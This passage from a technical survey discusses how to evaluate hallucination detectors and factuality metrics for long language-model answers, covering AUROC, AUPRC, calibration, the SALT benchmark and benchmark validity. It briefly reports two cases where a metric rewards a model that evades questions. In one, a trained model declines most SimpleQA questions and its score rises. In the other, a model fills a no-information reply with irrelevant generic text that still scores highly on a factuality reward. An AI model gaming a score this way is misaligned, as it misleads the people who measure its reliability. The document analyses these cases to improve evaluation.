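AUROC does not measure what share of a detector's flags are right. The detector described earlier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of claims are false, it produces 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms per 1,000 claims, so only about 30% of its flags are right. With the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of its flags to be right, and to about 1% for 80% to be right.

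Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many errors they place among the most suspect claims. Suppose detector P ranks 40 of the 50 false claims at the top of these 1,000 claims and the other ten at the bottom. Detector Q ranks 190 true claims first, then all 50 false ones, then the remaining true ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but someone who checks the 40 most suspect claims would find 40 errors with P and none with Q.

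The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall, is about 0.81 for P and 0.11 for Q. A detector that gives every claim the same score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of false claims, here 0.05.

Readers also need to know which claims count as positives (the ones to find) when the AUPRC is calculated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports an AUPRC of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.72 for one method on GPT-4o's biographies. These figures are consistent only if the true claims are the positives. Since 79% of the claims were true, a detector that guessed at random would have had an AUPRC of 0.79.

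F1 can mislead in the same way. The study also tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. For one method, the F1 on Llama 4's biographies was about 0.81 whether the threshold came from other biographies or from answers about science and geography. Accepting every claim would also give an F1 of about 0.81, because 69% of the claims were true. The thresholds probably accepted nearly every claim, so the matching scores don't show that the threshold transfers well.

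Labelling mistakes lower a detector's measured AUROC more when false claims are rare. Amit and colleagues calculate that if a benchmark has equal numbers of true and false claims, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers a perfect detector's AUROC from 1 to 0.90. If only 5% of claims are false, flipping the same share of labels lowers it to about 0.66. In a set of 1,000 claims, 140 would then be labelled false, and 95 of those would actually be true.

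### Calibration error and the prediction rejection ratio

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts claims into groups with similar scores:

ECE = the sum over groups of (share of all claims in the group) × |average score − share of false claims in the group|

The detector in the opening example has an ECE of 0 because exactly 10% of the claims it scored 0.1 were false, and exactly 90% of the claims it scored 0.9 were false. Perfect calibration is therefore not evidence that a detector can find the error in an answer.

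In practice, some detectors rank claims well but are poorly calibrated. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*, a method based on PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, had an AUROC of 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 0.71. PageRank scores add up to 1, so with dozens of claims, each claim's score is close to 0. If these scores are read as confidence, they imply that almost every claim is false.

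Rescaling the scores on labelled data can fix this, but it may harm the ranking. Amit and colleagues replaced each score with the share of correct items in its group. This gave the lowest calibration error of the methods they tested but lowered AUROC. One likely reason is that items in a group then have the same score. Developers who rescale should report the AUROC of the scores that users will see.

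The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a system gains by removing suspect claims. It starts with all the claims, deletes them one at a time from most to least suspect, and averages the share of true claims among those left. The result is compared with deleting claims at random and with deleting all the false ones first:

PRR = (detector's average − random average) / (perfect average − random average)

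A perfect detector has a PRR of 1, random deletion has a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR is worse than random. In the earlier ranking of the ten Brandvik claims, the share of true claims rises from 0.70 to 1 after five deletions. This share averages 0.904 over zero to nine deletions, compared with 0.700 for random deletion and 0.935 for perfect deletion, so the PRR is 0.87. Amit and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between PRR and pooled AUROC, so reporting both adds little.

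A single point on the deletion curve is easier to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*, deleting the less certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. That loss might be acceptable to a user who wants a short, reliable summary, but probably not to one who needs complete notes.

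### SALT

Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its tasks have only one correct answer, and a program computes it in advance, so the labels do not depend on human annotators or a judge. There are six main tasks:

| Task | What the model must write | Problems | Units |
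|---|---|---|---|
| Code | the output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | every variable whose truth value can be deduced, with that value | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | the entries of the product | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | the matching letter for each letter of a sequence | 300 | 28,972 |
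| Words collection | all words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

More than half of the 54,797 units come from DNA translation, but Amit and colleagues average the scores for the six tasks so that each task has equal weight. They report two more tasks, on mazes and abstract puzzles, separately because they did not run every model on them. Some of the answers are short, with matrix products averaging fewer than three entries, compared with about 97 letters for the DNA answers.

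Amit and colleagues call the smallest unit an atom, meaning a single item such as a matrix entry. They also score lines, such as a row of a matrix. An atom is correct only if it exactly matches the expected atom in the same position, so −135 gets no credit when the answer is 135.

Amit and colleagues tested over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured confidence by combining the token probabilities of the final answer in several ways, and by asking models how confident they were. Token probabilities did better on both ranking and calibration. For ranking, the best measure was the sum of the log probabilities.

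Many models had a within-answer AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.7 for atoms, so their confidence was sometimes no better than chance at showing which parts of an answer were wrong. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atoms.

SALT also shows that errors can cluster in the same answers. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors caused later ones, Amit and colleagues edited DNA answers and had the model rewrite a later letter. In this task, an early mistake does not change the correct later letters. Introducing errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by about 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by about 12.

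This clustering helps a detector get a high pooled AUROC, because the detector only has to find the answers that went wrong. Accuracy in SALT also tended to fall later in an answer, and hallucinations in HalluEntity were similarly more common at the end of a sentence. A useful baseline is therefore the within-answer AUROC of a detector that simply rates later claims as more suspect.

### Reasoning and confidence

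Reasoning made the models in SALT more accurate, but their confidence became a worse guide to which parts of their answers were wrong. Amit and colleagues compared models trained to reason with ordinary models of the same design and size, and also prompted the ordinary models to work step by step.

The paper's main text reports that reasoning lowers AUROC by 23.3%. An appendix reports median falls of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts, and 11.6% for the two combined. From a starting AUROC of 0.80, a 23.3% fall would leave 0.61 and a 5% fall would leave 0.76. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

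One possible explanation is that SALT measures confidence only in the final answer. If a model gets a wrong number while reasoning and then copies it into its answer, it may give the copied number a probability close to 1. Doubt expressed during the reasoning would not affect the score. Amit and colleagues use AUROC pooled over lines as their main measure of ranking, so the effect within individual answers could differ.

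Calibration improved with reasoning, but higher accuracy accounted for the improvement. When Amit and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, reasoning had no clear effect of its own on calibration error.

### SALT as a substitute for factual prose

SALT's exact labels mark an item wrong if it is out of position, even when it belongs in the list. Suppose the correct list is "red blue green black" and a model writes "red green black". Only "red" counts as correct, because the other words are one position too early. The model did find "green" and "black" in the passage, so it may have been justifiably confident about them. Allowing for such shifts raised measured accuracy, especially in the logic task. Amit and colleagues accept that shifts may partly explain why ranking was worse for atoms than for lines. Recalculating the within-answer AUROC after aligning the lists would show how much the shifts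 matter.

The tasks also differ from factual writing in ways that could raise or lower the AUROC. A biography mixes well-known facts with obscure ones, so its errors may be easier to rank than those in a DNA translation, where each letter is about as easy as the next. On the other hand, token probabilities in a sentence can reflect a choice between phrasings, while a matrix entry can be written only one way.

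Confidence measures ranked in a fairly similar order on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 for line-level AUROC. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, was weak. SALT is therefore a good check on whether a detector can find errors in computed answers, but a poor basis for choosing one to check biographies.

The range of 0.45 to 0.7 also comes only from detectors that use token probabilities or stated confidence. Amit and colleagues did not test probes, repeated samples or web search.

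### Scoring claims and sentences

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* compares ways of using repeated samples to score the claims or whole sentences in a factual answer. It uses 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each request once to produce the answer being scored, then ten more times to produce the samples.

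The simplest method uses a small language model to estimate the probability that a sampled answer implies a claim. The average over the samples is the confidence in the claim:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)/m

Here pⱼ is the probability that sample j implies the claim, and m is the number of samples. If seven of ten new biographies clearly say that Brandvik taught at the Bergen conservatory, and three do not mention it, the confidence is about 0.7.

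A more complex method collects the claims from all the sampled answers, links each claim to the answers that imply it, and gives higher confidence to claims that are more central in this network. Another turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and measures how consistent the replies are.

The table gives each method's range of AUROC across the five models, using the method's best version for each model. The last column shows how many extra calls to a large language model each method needs for an answer with 25 claims, calculated from the study's formulas.

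| Unit | Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | implied by the samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| claim | network of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| claim | questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| sentence | implied by the samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 10 |
| sentence | matched to similar sentences in the samples | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |

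The simplest method is the best choice here. The network needs almost three times as many calls for a gain of at most about 0.01, and that gain may come from choosing the best of several versions on the test data. Five samples would have been enough for the simplest method, since adding more typically raised its AUROC by less than 0.01.

Questions worked badly partly because many have more than one right answer. A model could answer "What did Brandvik write?" with "symphonies" one time and "*The Salt Road*" the next. Both are right, but the method would treat the difference as a sign of uncertainty.

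Claims and sentences are labeled differently, so the higher AUROC for claims does not show that dividing a text more finely makes the same errors easier to find. Any false claim can make a sentence wrong, and only 35% to 58% of the sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. The sentence labels also seem less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and when GPT-4o regraded a sample, the kappa between the two models was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. Noisier labels would lower the measured AUROC for sentences.

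SALT reported the opposite result, with better ranking for larger units. The two studies used different tasks and measures of confidence, so neither settles whether small units are generally easier to rank. A benchmark should report results for both claims and sentences, and use the same claim labels to decide which sentences are wrong.

### Adapting methods made for short answers

Many detectors take a question and a short reply and return one score. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tried to adapt 19 such methods to long answers by dividing each answer into claims. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 50 questions from FActScore's biographies and 50 from LongFact. The labels came from SAFE, the automatic checker that uses web search, so they include its mistakes.

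Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of giving a claim to a short-answer method:

- Use the original request as the question and the claim as the reply.
- Write a new question that the claim answers, and use the claim as the reply.
- Write a new question, have the model answer it again, and score the new answer. If the new answer does not match the claim, treat the claim as maximally uncertain.

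Having the model answer a new question generally worked best, and using the original request worked worst. With the original request, a claim's token probabilities may be low just because the claim is an odd reply, as "She taught at the Bergen conservatory" would be to "Tell me about Ottilie Brandvik". Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores usually helped. PRR was still lower for these long answers than for short ones such as those in TriviaQA, where the best single method reached 0.78 with Llama-3-8B and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini.

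These results do not contradict the poor performance of question-based methods in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*. Bakman and colleagues compared such methods with other ways of adapting short-answer methods, but did not compare them with checking whether repeated long answers imply the claim. Their best version also used five questions per claim instead of one. Five questions and five new answers for each of 25 claims would require well over 100 extra model calls, so the method would need a clear advantage to be worthwhile.

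Bakman and colleagues also tested whether thresholds carry over between datasets, though only on short answers. They chose thresholds to give a target recall on one dataset and measured how far recall was from the target on another. One method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, its recall missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds came from other TriviaQA questions, and by 25.5 points when they came from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was more stable, missing by 3.5 and 7.3 points.

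Precision and recall are likely to look better than they will in use if the threshold is chosen on the test set. Benchmark makers should provide a separate set of labelled answers for choosing thresholds and, ideally, another on different subjects to show how much performance drops.

### Uncertainty and four kinds of hallucination

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks. They used three older open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, with about 2,000 test questions or prompts per task. Each task has its own definition of a bad answer:

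| Task | What counts as a bad answer |
|---|---|
| RAGTruth | any passage that the supplied text contradicts or does not support |
| PreciseWikiQA | a wrong short answer |
| LongWiki | a long answer with an F1@32 below 0.5 |
| NonExistentRefusal | treating an invented person or thing as real |

Agnimo and colleagues needed token probabilities for the answers in RAGTruth, which other researchers had already collected and labelled. They fed each stored answer back into the model that wrote it and recorded the probability of every token. Makers of other benchmarks can add token probabilities later in the same way if they have kept the exact prompt and an open copy of the model.

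The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Some measures did badly almost everywhere, but the order of the others changed considerably with the task or model. Some measures also ranked the answers in much the same order despite needing different amounts of computation, so the ones that needed more added little.

However, every label in this study applies to a whole answer, so the results cannot show how well the measures find false claims. The LongWiki rule is especially poor for judging this because F1@32 also depends on the number of true claims. An answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores 0.48 and counts as bad, while one with 32 true claims and 30 false ones scores 0.68 and counts as good. For some results, Agnimo and colleagues also use F1@32 without a cut-off, which avoids the arbitrary boundary but still lowers the score for both errors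 and omissions.

### Combining claim scores into an answer score

Some decisions do apply to a whole answer, such as whether to send it, withhold it or ask a person to check it. A detector that scores claims then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose its scores are well calibrated and it rates three answers:

| Answer | Claim scores | Mean | Maximum | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
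| C | one at 0.90, nine at 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| D | forty at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| E | five at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

Each rule ranks a different answer as the worst. The mean ranks E worst because E has the highest expected share of false claims. The mean is the right figure for choosing the draft that is most accurate for its length.

The maximum is highest for C, which contains one claim that is very probably false. It suits a system that stops an answer, or sends a claim to a specialist, whenever any single claim looks bad enough. But it doesn't reflect how many claims are moderately doubtful, and it tends to rise with length because longer answers have more claims that could trigger a false alarm.

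The expected number of errors in an answer is the sum of its claim scores. Selecting by this sum gives D, where an editor should expect to correct about four claims. An organization with limited time for checking could use the sum to estimate how much work each answer needs. The sum is valid even if errors are clustered, but the scores must be calibrated. PageRank scores, for example, would have to be rescaled first.

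None of these rules directly estimates the chance that an answer contains any error. If errors are independent, that chance is:

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n claims. This gives 92% for C, 98.5% for D and 83% for E. But if D's claims are either all true or all false, because the model has confused two people, the chance is only 10%. SALT's results suggest that errors in long answers can be far from independent, so anyone using this formula should check it against the share of answers that really contain an error.

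*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* compared several ways of combining the confidence scores within an answer. The mean worked best overall. Using the lowest score instead reduced the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But the paper measured accuracy as the share of claims that were true, which naturally favours the mean, so a hospital can't rely on this result when deciding whether a reply contains a dangerous mistake.

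For that decision, each claim's score can be multiplied by the harm an error in it would cause before the scores are added up. A 5% chance of a wrong drug dose would then count for more than a 50% chance of a wrong middle name, if the wrong dose is rated more than ten times as harmful. As with the weights for omitted facts, someone has to set these harm ratings before seeing the detector's scores.

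### What to report

The results for each detector should include at least the following figures:

- Within-answer AUROC, averaged over answers, with the number of answers that contain both true and false claims.
- Pooled AUROC, before and after replacing each claim's score with the average for its answer.
- The share of false claims in the test set, and the AUPRC with false claims as the positives.
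- Precision and recall at a threshold chosen on separate answers, plus the precision to expect at a realistic error rate.
- Calibration error, if users will see the scores as probabilities or add them up.
- A result for whole answers, with the rule for combining scores and the decision it is meant to support.
- The within-answer AUROC of claim position alone, as a baseline.
- The cost per answer, in model calls, searches, computing time and money.

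Researchers should report the computation used in the whole process, including dividing the answer into claims and generating any samples. They should also state what access to the model the detector needs. Claim-by-claim methods need more computation for longer answers, so a single average can be misleading. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*, checking claims against ten samples takes 11 extra calls whether the answer has 25 claims or 50, but writing one question per claim and sampling the replies takes 176 calls for 25 claims and 351 for 50.

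## Testing whether the metric is valid

A score can rise while the thing it should measure gets worse. Amatya and colleagues found an example in KnowRL, a method for training models to be more factual. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the model scored 2.00% before the training and 5.71% after it, but the score excludes questions the model declines to answer. The original model declined 10% of the questions and got nine right, while the trained model declined 93% and got two right.

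Both percentages correctly measure how often an attempted answer is right, but they are poor evidence that the training gave the model more knowledge. Since a score can be valid for one use but not another, benchmark makers have to say which use they intend and defend it.

### From a score to a use

The makers of a detector benchmark might want to argue that a detector with a within-answer AUROC of 0.80 will help medical editors find errors in drafts. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

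- The labels are accurate enough to show which claims are false.
- The benchmark's answers and errors resemble the ones that editors see.
- The AUROC reflects an ability to find errors, and not a preference for something that often accompanies them, such as length.
- Editors who see the detector's scores miss fewer errors or finish sooner.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. Psychologists, who have long had to test things they cannot observe directly, have names for the main kinds:

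| Evidence | Name | How to collect it for mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept | content validity | Experts list the kinds of claim and error that matter, then check that the benchmark contains them. |
| Agreement with expert judgement | criterion validity | Specialists label a random sample without seeing the existing labels. |
| Agreement with other measures of the same thing | convergent validity | Researchers compare the ranking of detectors with the ranking on another set of long answers. |
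| Independence from other things | discriminant validity | Researchers check whether length, position or style can account for the scores. |
| Prediction of outcomes | predictive validity | Researchers measure the errors that readers miss and the time they spend checking. |

Face validity means only that a benchmark looks reasonable. This is weak evidence that the benchmark is valid, since ROUGE labels also looked reasonable to many researchers.

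### What benchmark makers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide evidence of validity. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445 benchmarks.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of validity, even though merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

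These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything published after 2024. It covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so the figures for hallucination benchmarks alone could be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. One is to measure the parts of a concept separately, which for mixed answers means separate figures for false claims, hedges and omissions. Another is to keep skills that the benchmark is not supposed to test from affecting the score. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its makers used to study reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they suggest letting it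 answer with an expression that a program then evaluates. Similarly, giving every detector the same published claims keeps a detector from losing points for dividing the text badly.

Content validity also depends on how a benchmark's makers chose its examples. About 12% of the benchmarks used only readily available examples, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For long answers, biographies are the easiest source, and their facts are mostly names, dates and jobs. A benchmark made only of biographies may be a valid test of how well a detector works on biographies, but its makers would need more evidence before recommending that detector for medical advice, where conditions and causes matter more.

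### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers often label a short answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared labels from ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels. Three people labelled each of 200 answers by Mistral-7B, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people considered only 40% of the answers flagged by ROUGE to be wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the judge. One passage of the paper gives ROUGE high precision and poor recall, which contradicts the paper's own table. The sample deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these rates would not apply to a random sample.

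The choice of labels also changed which detector looked best. The table gives each detector's AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet analyse the model's internal states.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
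| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the fall is about 31%. ROUGE labels don't raise every detector's score. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.789 with the judge's labels and 0.733 with ROUGE labels.

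In one experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers added no information, yet four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. The extra words lowered the answers' ROUGE scores, so correct answers could be labeled as hallucinated. If a detector's score also changes with length, the detector appears to have predicted these supposed errors.

The judge's labels are better, but they count refusals as hallucinations even though a refusal contains no false claim. A detector that recognizes the phrase "I don't know" would therefore gain points on this test without finding any errors.

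### Agreement among metrics

Valid measures of the same thing should broadly agree. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of hallucination metric on four datasets of dialogue and questions, using 37 models, and found that most correlations between metrics were weak.

Few of the metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues tested agreed consistently with people. One classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. A consistency checker averaged 0.50, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average, 0.74. The study used weighted F1 for some metrics and the area under the precision-recall curve for others, so small differences between the averages mean little.

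Even when metrics agreed, the agreement was sometimes uninformative. On two datasets, the consistency checker and a measure of similarity to the source text shared over 80% of their correct verdicts, but both had labelled every answer as hallucinated, and most of the answers were. If 85% of answers are hallucinated, two metrics that label every answer that way will agree completely and each be right 85% of the time. Either one would have a kappa of 0 when compared with a metric that can distinguish good answers from hallucinated ones.

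When two metrics disagree, neither is necessarily invalid. The Gemma models in the study often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but higher scores from GPT-4. The similarity metric rewards an answer for using the source, while the GPT-4 metric penalizes unsupported statements, so they should score a refusal differently.

Metrics can also disagree because they are noisy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes several measures of one ability as sharing a common signal, to which each measure adds its own errors. If those errors are independent, two measures can correlate no more strongly than:

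highest possible correlation = √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variation that is not random error. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even two measures of exactly the same underlying ability would correlate at only 0.75. Benchmark makers should therefore estimate reliability before judging a correlation of 0.6 disappointing.

If a benchmark tests long factual answers, its rankings of detectors should also correlate more strongly with those from similar benchmarks than with those from different tests, such as a set of mathematics problems. SALT would fail this check as a test of factual prose, because its rankings agreed better with a mathematics competition than with a test of general knowledge.

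### Errors shared by labels and detectors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some labelling errors do much more damage than others. If the errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour one detector over another. For claims, the relationship is:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

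In this formula, a is the share of claims labelled false that really are false, and b is the share labelled true that really are true. If both are 0.9, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 will have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap between them narrows but their order stays the same.

The ranking of detectors can change if the same feature influences both the labels and a detector's scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and half of each group come from long answers. One detector flags every claim from a long answer, so its true AUROC is 0.50. The labels wrongly mark 20 true claims as false. If these 20 are spread evenly between long and short answers, the detector still gets 0.50. If all 20 come from long answers, it gets 0.60, even though it still can't distinguish true claims from false ones. A better detector, with a true AUROC of 0.70 and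 scores that don't depend on length, would fall to 0.67, so its lead would shrink from 0.20 to 0.06.

Santilli and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty against seven kinds of automatic label. Answer length did well as a detector when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language-model judges produced the labels. Four people labelled 450 answers, and their agreement with the prompted judge (a kappa of 0.80 to 0.85) was about the same as their agreement with one another. Their kappa with a common version of ROUGE was about 0.2 when the threshold was 0.3, and 0 when it was 0.5.

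The evidence on length is somewhat inconsistent. Even with judge labels, *The Illusion of Progress* found that the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72, close to the scores of several established detectors. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which may explain part of the difference. Counting refusals as hallucinations may also explain part of it. Both studies used short answers.

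Within-answer AUROC removes the effect of answer length, but not of other features that influence both the correctness labels and the detector's scores. Obscurity is probably the most worrying of these. Web searches often fail to confirm true claims about little-known subjects, and models tend to be less certain about the same claims. If "no evidence found" counts as false, detectors based on uncertainty could score higher by flagging obscure claims, even when they are true. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary could also affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence.

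Benchmark makers can look for shared errors by scoring the detectors twice on the same claims, once with the automatic labels and once with expert labels. Lower scores for every detector would suggest ordinary noise. If some detectors' scores fall far more than others' under the expert labels, the automatic labels favour those detectors.

### Repeated runs and changed judges

A metric also has to give similar results across repeated runs. Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Small differences can cancel out in the average score, so this alone does not make the average unreliable. The problem is more serious for a detector benchmark, because a claim that appears in only one run can't have a stable label.

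A test of FactAlign, a training method, showed how much average scores can vary between scoring runs. Scoring one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. An apparent gain of 2.7 points for FactAlign was within that range. Scoring the trained and untrained models together on 190 prompts, with the same judge and search setup, again gave a gain of 2.7 points, but with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2. This is much better evidence of a real improvement on that metric.

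When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o as the grader of short answers to TruthfulQA, up to a third of the labels changed. Yet the untrained model's accuracy rose only from 42% to 47%, and the two training methods that had scored very badly still did. Average accuracy can therefore stay fairly stable even when many individual labels change. This matters more for testing detectors, which requires the right label on each claim, than for comparing models.

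Several scoring choices moved the results more than any training method did:

- Changing K, the target number of claims in F1@K, from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33, although its answers were the same.
- One model often gave answers with no checkable claims. Counting these as zero gave it a precision of 0.10, and leaving them out gave 0.78.
- Removing claims that did not address the question lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual requests.

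The last figures probably overstate the problem, because human annotators agreed with the relevance filter on only 55% of the claims it rejected. But some claims were clearly irrelevant. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This reply scored 0.93 for factuality under the training reward.

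None of the five training methods substantially improved factuality on the common benchmark. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are too noisy for this to prove the methods are useless. But it suggests that a published gain of two or three points needs a repeat run and a second judge before anyone relies on it.

### Claims from the same answer

Many benchmarks report thousands of claims, but these carry less information than their number suggests, because errors cluster in the same answers. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect:

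design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same answer. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 2,000/4.8 ≈ 417 independent ones.

If 10% of the claims are false, treating all 2,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, while the adjusted margin is 2.9 points. A two-point difference between models could look convincing with the first margin but not with the second.

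Spreading the same labelling work over more answers helps a great deal:

| 2,000 labelled claims | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers, 20 claims each | 4.8 | 417 |
| 400 answers, 5 claims each | 1.8 | 1,111 |
| 2,000 answers, 1 claim each | 1.0 | 2,000 |

Labelling more claims in the same 100 answers would soon stop helping. At this correlation, the claims from those answers could never provide more information than 500 independent claims, however long the answers were.

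Labelling one claim per answer is not enough for a benchmark of mixed answers, because within-answer AUROC needs several true and false claims from each answer. Even a sample of five claims may contain no errors. A reasonable compromise is to label every claim in some answers and a few random claims in many others. The fully labelled answers can be used to test detectors, and the larger sample to estimate the overall error rate.

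The formula applies to averages, such as the share of false claims, and assumes answers of equal length. It does not apply directly to AUROC, for which researchers can resample whole answers, keeping all the models' answers to the same question together. Benchmark makers should estimate ρ from a pilot, since 0.2 is only an illustration. If errors cluster more strongly than that, they will need more answers.

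### Tests by intervention

Correlations can leave it unclear what a metric responds to. A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer and check whether the score changes as it should. *MemWM* (2026) applied this test to metrics for text that predicts what will happen next in a simulated environment. Exact matching gave every harmless paraphrase a score of zero. Word overlap scored wrong predictions too high, averaging 0.93 after swaps of objects, places or other entities. The paper's own structured metric stayed at 1.00 for paraphrases and dropped to 0.15 for the swaps.

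The Brandvik answer can serve as an example for factual prose. It contains three false claims and has a Brier score of 0.234 (lower is better).

| Edit | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one false claim | "She conducted the Leipzig opera in 1899." | False claims rise from three to four, and the other labels stay the same. |
| Paraphrase | "Bergen was her birthplace." | Nothing changes. |
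| Pad with trivial truths | Five statements such as "An opera is a musical work." | The number of false claims and the coverage of essential facts stay the same. |
| Hedge a false claim | "She *probably* won the city's music prize in 1912." | The label stays false, and the Brier score improves to 0.180. |
| Hedge a true claim | "She was *probably* born in Bergen." | The label stays true, and the Brier score worsens to 0.250. |
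| Remove a hedge from a false claim | "She spent her last years in Copenhagen." | The label stays false, and the Brier score worsens to 0.288. |
| Reorder the claims | Her death comes first. | Nothing changes. |

The inserted claim has to be false beyond doubt and important enough to matter. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests factuality judges on altered answers, includes a prompt for ranking the terms in a text, with people, dates and numbers above vague references. Changing a term near the top of such a list is a fair test, but changing "several" to "a few" is not. Testers should also vary where they insert the error, in case the judge misses more errors near the end of a long answer.

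Paraphrases need checking because a rewrite can accidentally change a fact. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used GPT-4o to make seven kinds of edit that should preserve meaning, then checked them with a model that detects contradictions. Most kinds passed, but the model often flagged edits that introduced negation. The paper notes that a sentence-level checker may flag such edits as contradictions even when the summary as a whole means the same thing. People should therefore review at least a sample of the edits.

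A test that expects a paraphrase to leave the score unchanged also needs a margin, since VeriScore can extract different claims each time it runs on the same answer. Testers should first run the metric twice on the original answer, then check whether a paraphrase changes the score more than a second run does.

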